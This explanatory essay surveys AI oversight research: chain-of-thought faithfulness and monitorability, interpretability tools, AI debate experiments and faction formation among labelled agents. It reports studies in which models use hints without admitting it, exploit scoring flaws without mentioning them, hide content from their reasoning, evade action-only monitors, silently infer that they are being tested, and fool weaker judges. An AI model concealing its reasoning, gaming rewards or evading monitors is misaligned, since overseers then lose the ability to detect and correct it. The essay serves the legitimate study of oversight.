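Suppose a model answers 500 four-option questions, and on each one the researchers add a hint pointing to an option it did not choose. It switches to the hinted option on 150 questions. On another 20 it switches to one of the two remaining options. Those 20 changes show how much the model's answers vary by chance, at about 10 for each option. About 10 of the 150 switches to the hinted option were therefore probably chance too, which leaves 140 that the hint caused. If the chain of thought acknowledges using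 the hint in 42 cases, the faithfulness score is 42/140, or 30 per cent. In general,

faithfulness = *m* / (*s* − *r*/(*k* − 2)),

where *m* is the number of switches to the hinted option in which the model acknowledges the hint, *s* is the number of all switches to that option, *r* is the number of switches to other options, and *k* is the number of options per question.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with six types of hint. Some were harmless, such as a user mentioning an expert's opinion, while others were ethically questionable, such as a message offering an answer obtained through unauthorised access. On average, Claude acknowledged the hints it used 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

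The unfaithful explanations were longer on average than the faithful ones, so the models had not left out the hint to be brief. Both models were also less faithful on harder questions. Further training on difficult problems made Claude more faithful at first, but its faithfulness levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another.

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where a scoring flaw rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in less than 2 per cent of cases.

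These results show that an innocent-looking chain of thought doesn't rule out a hidden motive. They are weaker evidence on whether a model could carry out a complicated deception without writing anything down, because using a hint takes almost no work. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, found that models revealed much more when the harmful task was hard enough to require written steps.

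A chain of thought can also be incomplete and still contain enough information for a monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the paper behind OpenAI's December 2025 results, therefore used three kinds of test to measure whether a monitor could draw the right conclusion from the text. In the first, the researchers make a change, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether it affected the model. In the second, the monitor has to work out how the model reached its answer. In the third, it has to tell whether the answer has a particular property, such as flattering the user.

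The score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases that it passes. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of real cases and passes 90 per cent of harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches every real case but passes no harmless ones, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0.

Guan and colleagues found most leading models fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly, and longer chains of thought were generally more revealing. They also found that a company could get about the same ability from a smaller model that reasoned for longer as from a larger model that reasoned briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power.

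### Signs that monitoring is getting harder

Korbak and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, called monitoring of written reasoning imperfect but promising, and warned that it might be fragile. They asked developers to consider how their decisions in building a model would affect such monitoring, and to measure and report the results.

Early measurements were encouraging because they suggested that models might struggle to disguise their reasoning from a monitor. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought when told to, and that more training after the initial stage made them worse.

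By November OpenAI had become more pessimistic. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, tracked two measures through the stages of building a model: how well the model solves problems without a chain of thought, and how well it controls what it writes in one. Neither measures monitorability directly, but a model that does well on both has less need to reveal its reasoning and more ability to shape what it reveals.

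The first measure, the ability to solve problems without written steps, improved as base models improved. A base model comes from the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Developers judge it partly by its perplexity, which is lower for better models. If a model on average gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Models with lower perplexity were better at solving problems without written steps, and some changes to model architecture also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning, in which models practise on problems and receive rewards, could improve their control over the chain of thought, as could training on text written by other models. Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as companies make them more intelligent.

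Companies have strong commercial reasons to lower perplexity, regardless of how this affects monitoring. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link between lower perplexity and poorer monitorability, and asks every leading laboratory to publish its own figures, as OpenAI has.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, tests leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. AISI had warned of this in May in *Loss of Oversight*, which drew on interviews with 25 experts. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in the technical report behind the December findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some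 of the changes came faster than they had expected.

AISI used mathematics problems to measure how much a model can do without written working. It rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested earlier.

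Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without being told. In simulated tests with a monitor that saw only actions, the share of attempts that went undetected was at least three times as high for Claude Mythos 5.2 as for earlier models. This comparison excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which Mythos refused to try, and it used a pre-release version with safeguards switched off.

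Slanting an answer usually takes little reasoning. Choosing which three studies of the minimum wage to mention, for example, is much easier than solving a 40-minute competition problem. If a model can solve that problem without writing out its steps, it can probably slant an answer without doing so either, so finding nothing suspicious in a chatbot's reasoning about politics is weak evidence that its answer is fair. Written reasoning should reveal more about an agent that runs a propaganda campaign for weeks, because the agent has to keep track of its audiences, accounts and plans, and today's systems mostly do that in text.

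### Translating internal activity into text

The main alternative is to examine the model's calculations themselves, as a field called interpretability aims to do. A running model's state consists of long lists of numbers called activations. The simplest tools are probes, small programs trained to recognise one thing in those numbers, such as whether the model treats a statement as false. A probe takes little computing power to run but can detect only what it was trained to recognise.

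*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general tool, developed at Anthropic, that uses two copies of the model being studied. The first copy receives an activation and describes it in ordinary language. The second tries to reconstruct the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

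A similar check would be to translate a letter into French and have someone else translate it back. If the result matches the original, the French version probably kept most of the content.

The descriptions became more informative as training went on. Some included details the model had inferred about the user, such as gender or occupation. Such descriptions could help explain why, in the political audits, models moved to the right for people who seemed conservative. A model might never write that it has guessed a user's politics, but a description of its activations could include the guess. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool also found cases in which the model had inferred that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

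The method shares a weakness with written reasoning. Training rewards descriptions that help with reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true or readable ones. A description could include a plausible detail that the activation does not contain, or leave out something important that barely affects the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main examples with independent methods, and an auditor would have to do the same.

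In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic is now concentrating on tools like this. The company's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work, but this proved difficult. Practical tools have also become more urgent, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could. Translation into text has gone better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on it, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

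Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on practical problems where they can measure progress.

### What developers see and what users are shown

Unlike the people discussed so far, most users don't have access to the complete chain of thought or the model's activations. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning and displayed a summary written by a model, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons. DeepSeek-R1, released four months later with open weights, showed its reasoning in full.

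| | Developer | Outside evaluator | User of a closed chatbot | Person running an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Complete reasoning | Yes | If the developer agrees | Often only a summary | Yes |
| Activations | Yes | If the developer agrees | No | Yes |
| Training records | Yes | If the developer agrees or the law requires it | No | Only what the developer publishes |

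Developers can combine several of these sources. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's own use of its models. Probes on the activations run first, followed by an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates suspicious cases and a further automated investigation. People respond to what the system finds.

A summary can lose further information, because the model that writes it may omit the one revealing line from a long chain of thought. The provider also decides what the summary should contain, so a provider that had told its chatbot to favour a party could tell the summariser not to mention the instruction. Users would have to trust that the summary was genuine, as they would with a published system prompt.

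Internal monitoring is a safeguard against a model with aims of its own, because the developer wants to find those aims. It does little against a provider that deliberately steers its model, because the people reading the reasoning work for the company that gave the instruction. Detecting such steering usually depends on someone outside the company having access.

### The case for requiring visible reasoning

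*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) asked companies to preserve visible reasoning voluntarily. The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed how difficult that could be. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) described a model that performed better but was harder to monitor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that he has warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. A company that holds back alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is a common reason for a rule that binds everyone.

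Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that companies must not make AI harder to scrutinise in order to make it more capable. They point to a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems. Without a record of a system's reasoning, investigators may be unable to tell whether it misunderstood its instructions, followed them or had some other aim. The same would be true of a chatbot that had misled voters.

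Europe already has a modest version of such a rule. According to Constantin, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models implements the 2025 paper's request by having developers send the AI Office a report that must cover how well they can monitor their models. The public does not receive the report.

Visible reasoning also doesn't have to get worse. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its answer. They measured how informative it was by mutual information, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer. For example, if yes and no are equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit. If the reasoning lets a reader predict the answer correctly 90 per cent of the time, the uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits, so the mutual information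 is about 0.53 bits.

The training helped in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. It also made unsafe answers easier to predict in models they had not altered this way. It is still unclear whether the method can offset the much larger pressures in training a leading model. A chain of thought can also make an answer easy to predict without showing why the model chose it.

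### Objections

Evidence that written reasoning is often unfaithful weakens the case for requiring it, but it undermines a clean inspection result more than a suspicious one. Suppose that one chatbot in ten is secretly steered, and that a monitor reading the chatbots' reasoning flags 30 per cent of the steered ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 chatbots, it would flag 30 that are steered and 9 that are not, so a flagged chatbot has a 77 per cent chance of being steered. Of the 961 it passes, 70 are steered, so a pass only lowers the chance from 10 per cent to about 7. The record is still worth keeping because a flag is a strong reason to investigate, but it would be a mistake for a law to treat a clean chain of thought as proof of honesty.

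Explanations can also persuade people instead of informing them. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was right. Sunnie Kim and colleagues found the same in their experiment with language models. In *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (2026), Brodsky reports research suggesting that automated monitoring can also fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

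This objection is strongest against showing reasoning to the public as a mark of trustworthiness. A long, orderly argument looks careful, and few users have time to check it. An opponent with a motive to find faults might expose weaknesses that a reader would miss. An auditor is better placed than a user because they can compare thousands of chains of thought with the answers that followed and repeat the hint test.

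The most serious technical objection is that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning less reliable for detecting misbehaviour. If a company penalises a model whenever its reasoning looks suspicious, the model can improve its score by behaving better or by writing more acceptable reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that strong penalties of this kind produced models that still misbehaved but no longer revealed it in their reasoning. The paper recommended leaving the chain of thought out of the reward, even though some of the resulting text may be unpleasant to read.

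That separation is hard to maintain. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training, against its own policy. It found no clear decline in how well the reasoning could be monitored, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

If regulators fined companies for embarrassing lines in a chain of thought, companies would train models not to write them. Showing raw reasoning to every user might have a similar effect, since companies don't want customers to read insults about themselves. A safer law would penalise companies for what their systems do, require them to keep the original reasoning for investigators, and forbid training that rewards a model for making its reasoning look good.

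Commercial secrecy is the objection companies have most reason to raise. A competitor can collect a model's reasoning and train its own system to imitate it, a practice known as distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, presents this as a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because the copied abilities may include cyberattack skills. This is a good reason not to publish every chain of thought in full, but a much weaker reason to refuse access to an evaluator who is bound by confidentiality and sees samples on the company's premises.

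A company could also publish the results of hint tests and its monitors' scores without releasing any reasoning. A regulator could use those figures to decide how much weight to give a clean chain of thought from that model. The company would need to update them with every new version, since AISI's estimate rose from 6 minutes to 40 in one generation of models.

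## Debate between AI systems before a human judge

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a person who may know much less than either of them decides which made the better case. The second system looks for weaknesses in the first one's explanation, which a reader would otherwise have to find alone. The method comes from research on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

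Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. It assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a system trained to win debates will learn to tell the truth, because a capable opponent would expose any falsehood.

### How an opponent exposes an omission

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with two debaters, Alice and Bob, who argue about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bali. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, a problem Bob had not mentioned. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind.

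A fact-checker would have found nothing false in the suggestion to visit Bali. Alice raised the passport problem because she stood to gain from it. Debate could therefore be a remedy for paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

Each debater chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side gains exactly what the other loses. A debater can win by refuting a single point, even if its opponent made several. This keeps the debate short, because it follows only the most disputed line of argument.

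Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a training method. A developer would hold many debates, reward the winners, and hope that the model learned to give answers that could withstand an opponent's criticism. Users would then see only the answer. A newspaper or public body could also hold a debate on a particular question and publish it.

The 2018 paper tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture, while the judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time. Neither program could fake a pixel, whereas a debater in a political argument can misquote a source.

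### Comparing debate with a single adviser

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question it. Usually, half of the assigned answers are wrong. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced this comparison. Consultancy resembles asking one chatbot for advice without knowing whether somebody has steered it.

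In early experiments, debates of one or two turns did not make judges significantly more accurate. Results improved when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge had not seen. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), for example, AI debaters argued about a science-fiction story that only they could read, and human judges reached the right answer more often than AI judges did. Such a judge starts with no opinion and learns about the story only from the debaters, whereas people asking about health or politics often have an opinion already.

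### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims from a set of 121 were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. Believing that masks work does not settle whether this claim is true, and participants with mainstream views were right only about 64 per cent of the time before receiving help.

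In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds and cited sources, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, one copy argued for its assigned side. The study covered 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
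| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

People with mainstream views and sceptics both gained about 7 points from debate. Final accuracy was higher after debate than after consultancy by 15.2 points among people with mainstream views and by 4.7 points among sceptics, though the sceptics' difference could be due to chance. The two groups differed mainly in how they reacted to a single consultant. When they were right and the consultant argued against them, people with mainstream views switched to the wrong answer in about 60 per cent of sessions, compared with about 39 per cent for sceptics.

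A consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time is much less reliable than most chatbots, so the comparison flatters debate. The figures from Rahman and colleagues allow a rough correction. People were right 83.9 per cent of the time after hearing a consultant that argued for the truth, and 37.4 per cent of the time after hearing one that argued for a falsehood. If an adviser is right with probability *p*, and people react to it in the same way, they will be right with probability

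0.839*p* + 0.374(1 − *p*).

This equals the 70.1 per cent achieved with debate when *p* is about 0.70, so a single adviser more reliable than that would serve people better than debate. Debate is most useful on subjects where the adviser is often wrong or where somebody has a motive to steer it. A chatbot that answers 95 per cent of questions correctly could still mislead people on the question that decides how they vote.

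### Judges facing unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on ten topics, including nuclear fusion and quantum computers. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate or talked to a consultant, and then chose again. The debaters and the consultant were all copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

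One debate was about American policy in the 1970s on supersonic passenger aircraft. The debater defending the true statement said that the United States had banned civil supersonic flights over its territory in 1973, and that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976. Its opponent claimed that the government had only funded research, and argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A reader who had never heard of Concorde might find the opponent's argument convincing.

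In the main debate experiment, the accuracy of 92 people rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Nineteen of them corrected a wrong answer, and four abandoned a right one. Among 80 people who talked to a single persuasive consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could be due to chance, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100.

The debate group started about ten points lower, which gave it more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by only 9 points, which could be due to chance in samples this small. Within the debate group, corrections clearly outnumbered new mistakes, which is better evidence that debate helped. Many people were still wrong after the debate. Among those who started with a false general belief, such as that nobody had built a working supersonic aircraft, accuracy rose from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent.

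Combining several people's verdicts helped somewhat. Carro and colleagues sorted judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and took a majority vote. These groups were right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. In another experiment, discussion among judges made them more confident but no more accurate. A court or newsroom using debate might therefore do better to collect separate verdicts than to ask its judges to agree.

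### When an AI system is the judge

Human judges are slow, so developers want to replace them with AI systems. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to models that were generally less capable than the debaters.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Could the change be due to chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Unlikely |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Unlikely |
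| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Unlikely |

Debate improved people's answers, while its effect on AI judges' accuracy ranged from a modest gain to a large loss. Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, ended up about as accurate as random guessing. Most of the AI judges were still more accurate than people after the debate, so the experiment doesn't show that people are better judges. The AI judges' advantage probably came from training data that already contained the facts.

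Carro and colleagues also told some AI judges what to believe about each subject. Whoever writes such instructions can largely determine the verdict. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told to hold the correct general belief, debate raised its accuracy slightly, from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent. With the false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent. Debate helped some other models correct the false belief, but even the most improved, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rose only from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent.

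Rahman and colleagues had been more optimistic about AI judges. When they gave GPT-4o descriptions of participants' backgrounds and beliefs, it judged 78.5 per cent of claims correctly after debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for the participants themselves. Every type of AI judge they tested did better with debate than with consultancy. This is compatible with the later results, since an AI judge can do better with two advisers than with one and still do worse than with none. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, fell to 76.6 per cent after consultancy.

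Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three. When all the members were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, those in the minority tended to give in to the majority whether or not it was right. In panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, however, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent.

### Debaters with positions of their own

Many political and moral questions have no agreed answer, so a judge's verdicts on them cannot be scored for accuracy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used 145 such questions to study the debaters instead, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They asked four models each question several times and in different wordings, and treated a model's consistent answer as its belief. The models then debated one another before an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

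All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own position. This supports the assumption behind debate only to the extent that the models' positions are right. If most models lean the same way politically, that side may have an advantage in every debate. The judge may also have influenced the result, since it chose the same side in about 85 per cent of repeated debates on a question, regardless of the debaters. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments without knowing which side the model favoured, it rated those against the model's own position as clearer and more relevant.

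The models also often switched to the side that the judge seemed likely to favour. Before some debates, the researchers described a judge whose views conflicted with the model's and asked it to choose a side to defend. For instance, a model that put duty above revenge might be told that the judge approved of vigilante justice. If debaters know who the judge is, both may therefore avoid the point that the judge least wants to hear.

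When the debaters took turns, the one who spoke last had a further advantage. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues had both sides write each round at the same time and swapped the order in which judges saw the arguments.

### The case for rivalry with rules

Debate deliberately makes AI systems compete, under rules that limit what they can do. Both sides answer the same question, get the same amount of space and address a judge who has no stake in the result. A debater can gain only by winning the judge's verdict, so it has a reason to disclose information. Rival agents without such rules may gain more by withholding it. Irving and colleagues compare debate to a trial, in which experts for each side explain their evidence to jurors without specialist knowledge.

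Debate is best suited to catching a model's own errors and hidden aims. It offers less protection from the provider, which may choose the debaters, write their instructions and train the judge. If a provider has trained its model to avoid a subject, a second copy will probably avoid it too. An independent organisation could hold debates between models from different companies, so that a model steered by its provider would face an opponent without the same instructions.

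Some researchers think rivalry is the wrong approach because it rewards persuasion. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI advisers work together to find exactly where they disagreed. Either adviser could then adopt the other's answer. On expert-level questions, weaker AI judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time with this method, compared with 49.2 per cent with standard debate.

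The version of debate in that comparison was stricter than the original, because each adviser had to defend its first answer to the end. The cooperative method also assumes that the advisers are honest. If they agree on a false answer, the judge will usually accept it. Jiang and colleagues consider both methods vulnerable to dishonest models, but in a debate the opponent still has a reason to object. Cooperation seems better suited to honest systems that make mistakes, and debate to cases where somebody may be trying to mislead.

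### When the better persuader wins

A debater could win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of by being right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this risk in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) by training a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticised each solution before the judge decided. The judge stayed much harder to fool, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic.

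The critic could also fool the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit fixed this, but also prevented the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. The researchers could see the critic fooling the judge only because each problem had a known answer, which most political questions lack.

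Supporters reply that persuasive skill should help the honest side more. The 2024 experiments with the science-fiction story supported this, since judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But the advantage may shrink as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes research in which debate worked best of four oversight methods, but all four worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

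A skilled debater might also hide a mistake in an argument so complicated that its opponent can't find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose different debate rules to deal with this in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*. Their solution remains theoretical, and an ordinary judge may still struggle to follow a long technical exchange.

A debater can manipulate the judge even when the judge reaches the correct verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win with several sets of true arguments, and can choose the set that also serves another purpose. Suppose the question is whether a city's crime rate fell last year. A debater could prove that it did using only examples of crimes by immigrants. The judge would reach the correct verdict but might also be left with a distorted view of immigrants.

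Holland and colleagues show mathematically that such effects can be too small in any one round to make a debater lose, yet add up over many rounds. They suggest that the opponent check for a consistent slant across several rounds as well as for errors in each one. This would reduce the particular effect they studied, but give the judge more work.

### Shared blind spots and collusion

Debaters cannot correct an error that they both make, and two copies of the same model have the same gaps in their knowledge. Rahman and colleagues used such copies in their experiments, as did Carro and colleagues in their 2026 experiments and Kenton and colleagues in training. Copies are, however, evenly matched, which Irving and colleagues consider important because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute.

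Using models from different companies would reduce this problem but not remove it, because their errors often overlap too. It would also make the sides less equal in skill. In the 2025 study, OpenAI's o3 won more than 70 per cent of its debates against the other three models. The organiser of a debate therefore has to balance equal skill against independence. One compromise is to hold each debate twice and have the models swap sides, so that the stronger model argues for each answer once.

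Collusion would be worse than a shared mistake, because two debaters could agree to hide something they both knew. The zero-sum rule is meant to prevent this. If Alice and Bob both conceal a fact, either can win by revealing it, and neither can be rewarded for keeping quiet. Irving and colleagues therefore reject rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, since the two could then gain by telling consistent lies. They worry that a very capable system might tamper with the software that runs the debate so that both sides win.

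The zero-sum rule works only if training has taught the debaters to look for chances to point out what their opponent left out. Two copies of a model that never learned to mention a subject may both stay silent about it without agreeing to. An organiser could test for this by secretly instructing one debater to leave out an important fact and recording how often its opponent brings it up.

### Questions with more than two sides

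The experiments asked judges to choose between two statements, but a question about housing policy may have five serious answers. The best answer may combine parts of several. A debate between two of the five could make the other three look irrelevant. Whoever picks the two sides then has much of the power that the debate is supposed to spread.

The original proposal is more flexible because the debaters can propose any answer, including that the question is too uncertain to settle. The judge should reward that answer if the debater defends it successfully. Irving and colleagues also consider debates with more than two agents, though these are harder to train and judge. Comparing every pair of five answers would take ten two-agent debates.

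Debate is also difficult to use when evidence accumulates from many sources. A debater can win by refuting one point, even if the conclusion rests on 20 weak pieces of evidence and would survive the loss of any one of them. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the stated confidence is too high. They concede that people often judge arguments about probability badly.

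### The cost of human attention

The debates in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes each, so 448 of them used roughly 82 hours of people's time. A chatbot that answers millions of questions a day could not have a person judge a debate about each one.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, reply that a judge may need to check very little. Suppose Alice writes out a calculation with 1,048,576 simple steps, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 binary digits to learn which step Bob means, because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, and 3 more to check that step's two inputs and its output. In general, the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 digits for a calculation with *s* such steps, so doubling its length adds only one digit.

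The proof assumes that Bob can find any error and that the judge can check a single step without making a mistake. Those assumptions suit arithmetic or computer code, but not a dispute about whether a summary of a war is fair, because no single step contains the unfairness. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that tasks with subjective or vague goals still need human judgement.

The 2018 proposal would instead reduce the cost by having people judge some debates and a model trained on their verdicts judge the rest. People could still judge a random sample to measure how often the model disagreed with them. Given how badly some AI judges did in 2026, that sample should include questions with known answers, so that the developer can tell whether the model or the people were wrong.

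## Experiments on AI agents that form factions

AI agents that share a task can split into rival camps without anyone asking them to, unlike in a debate, where people set AI systems against each other under agreed rules. Companies now combine agents from several developers to gather information, check one another's work and agree on an answer. If agents give more weight to claims from those that share their label than to the evidence, a false statement can spread within one camp while corrections from outside have no effect.

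Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether labels alone can cause such a split. They placed nine to 25 agents in cooperative games and varied what the agents knew about one another's model family, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. Factions formed in all 24 set-ups with visible labels and in none of the 12 without them.

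### Two games about agreement

In the first game, Leader Election, each agent votes for a leader in every round and sends its vote, with a short message, to two others of its choice. It sees only the messages that others send to it. The group succeeds if one candidate gets at least three-quarters of the votes within 20 rounds.

In the other game, Exclusion, agents vote to remove one another. Removing an agent requires about two-thirds of the votes, and the group succeeds once the number of agents left is no larger than the starting size of the smallest family. Nine agents from three equal families must therefore remove six. Neither game has a right answer, and no agent earns anything by helping its own family.

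Del Giudice and colleagues used five families of open-weight models: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. Groups of nine mixed three families, groups of 12 mixed four, and groups of 25 mixed all five. In some groups the families were equal in size, while in others one family was larger. They ran each set-up 50 times with hidden family labels, 50 with true labels and 50 with shuffled labels. In the shuffled version, a Qwen model might read that it was a Gemma model and another Qwen model was a GPT model.

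Shuffling the labels tests whether agents form factions by recognising their relatives' style of writing or by responding to the labels. Factions should follow the true families in the first case and the shuffled labels in the second.

### How to detect a faction

The researchers began by measuring who follows whose vote. Suppose agent A sends its vote to agent B in five rounds, and four of those times B votes the same way in the next round. The link from A to B has a strength of 4/5, or 0.8. Dividing by the number of messages stops a link from looking strong merely because two agents write to each other often.

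One measure of whether agents favour their own label is the average strength of links between agents with the same label, divided by the average for agents with different labels. A ratio above 1 means they do. In elections among nine agents, three from each of three families, the ratio was 2.46 with true labels.

Agents could lean towards their own label and still form one large bloc, so a high ratio doesn't prove that the group has split. The researchers therefore used a program that grouped agents into clusters by how often their votes matched, without using the labels. They scored how well the clusters matched the labels, with 0 for a match no better than chance and 1 for a perfect match. They counted a set-up as factional only if both the ratio and the clusters passed statistical tests.

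These are the cluster scores for nine agents from equal families:

| What the agents saw | Clusters compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | True families | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| True labels | True families | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled labels | Visible labels | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Shuffled labels | True families | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Shuffled colours | Visible colours | 0.28 | 0.95 |

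The factions mostly followed the false labels. They also formed when the researchers replaced family names with colours such as teal and coral, so the companies' reputations can't explain them. The models were poor at identifying themselves, which left them little basis for rejecting a false label. They named their own family only 35 per cent of the time when they had no label, and repeated a false label 78 per cent of the time.

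If agent B votes the same way as agent A, that doesn't prove A influenced B, because B might have voted that way anyway. But the researchers controlled which groups had labels, so the difference between groups with and without labels must come from the labels. This is true whether the agents persuaded one another or merely chose the same candidate for the same reason.

### One election among nine agents

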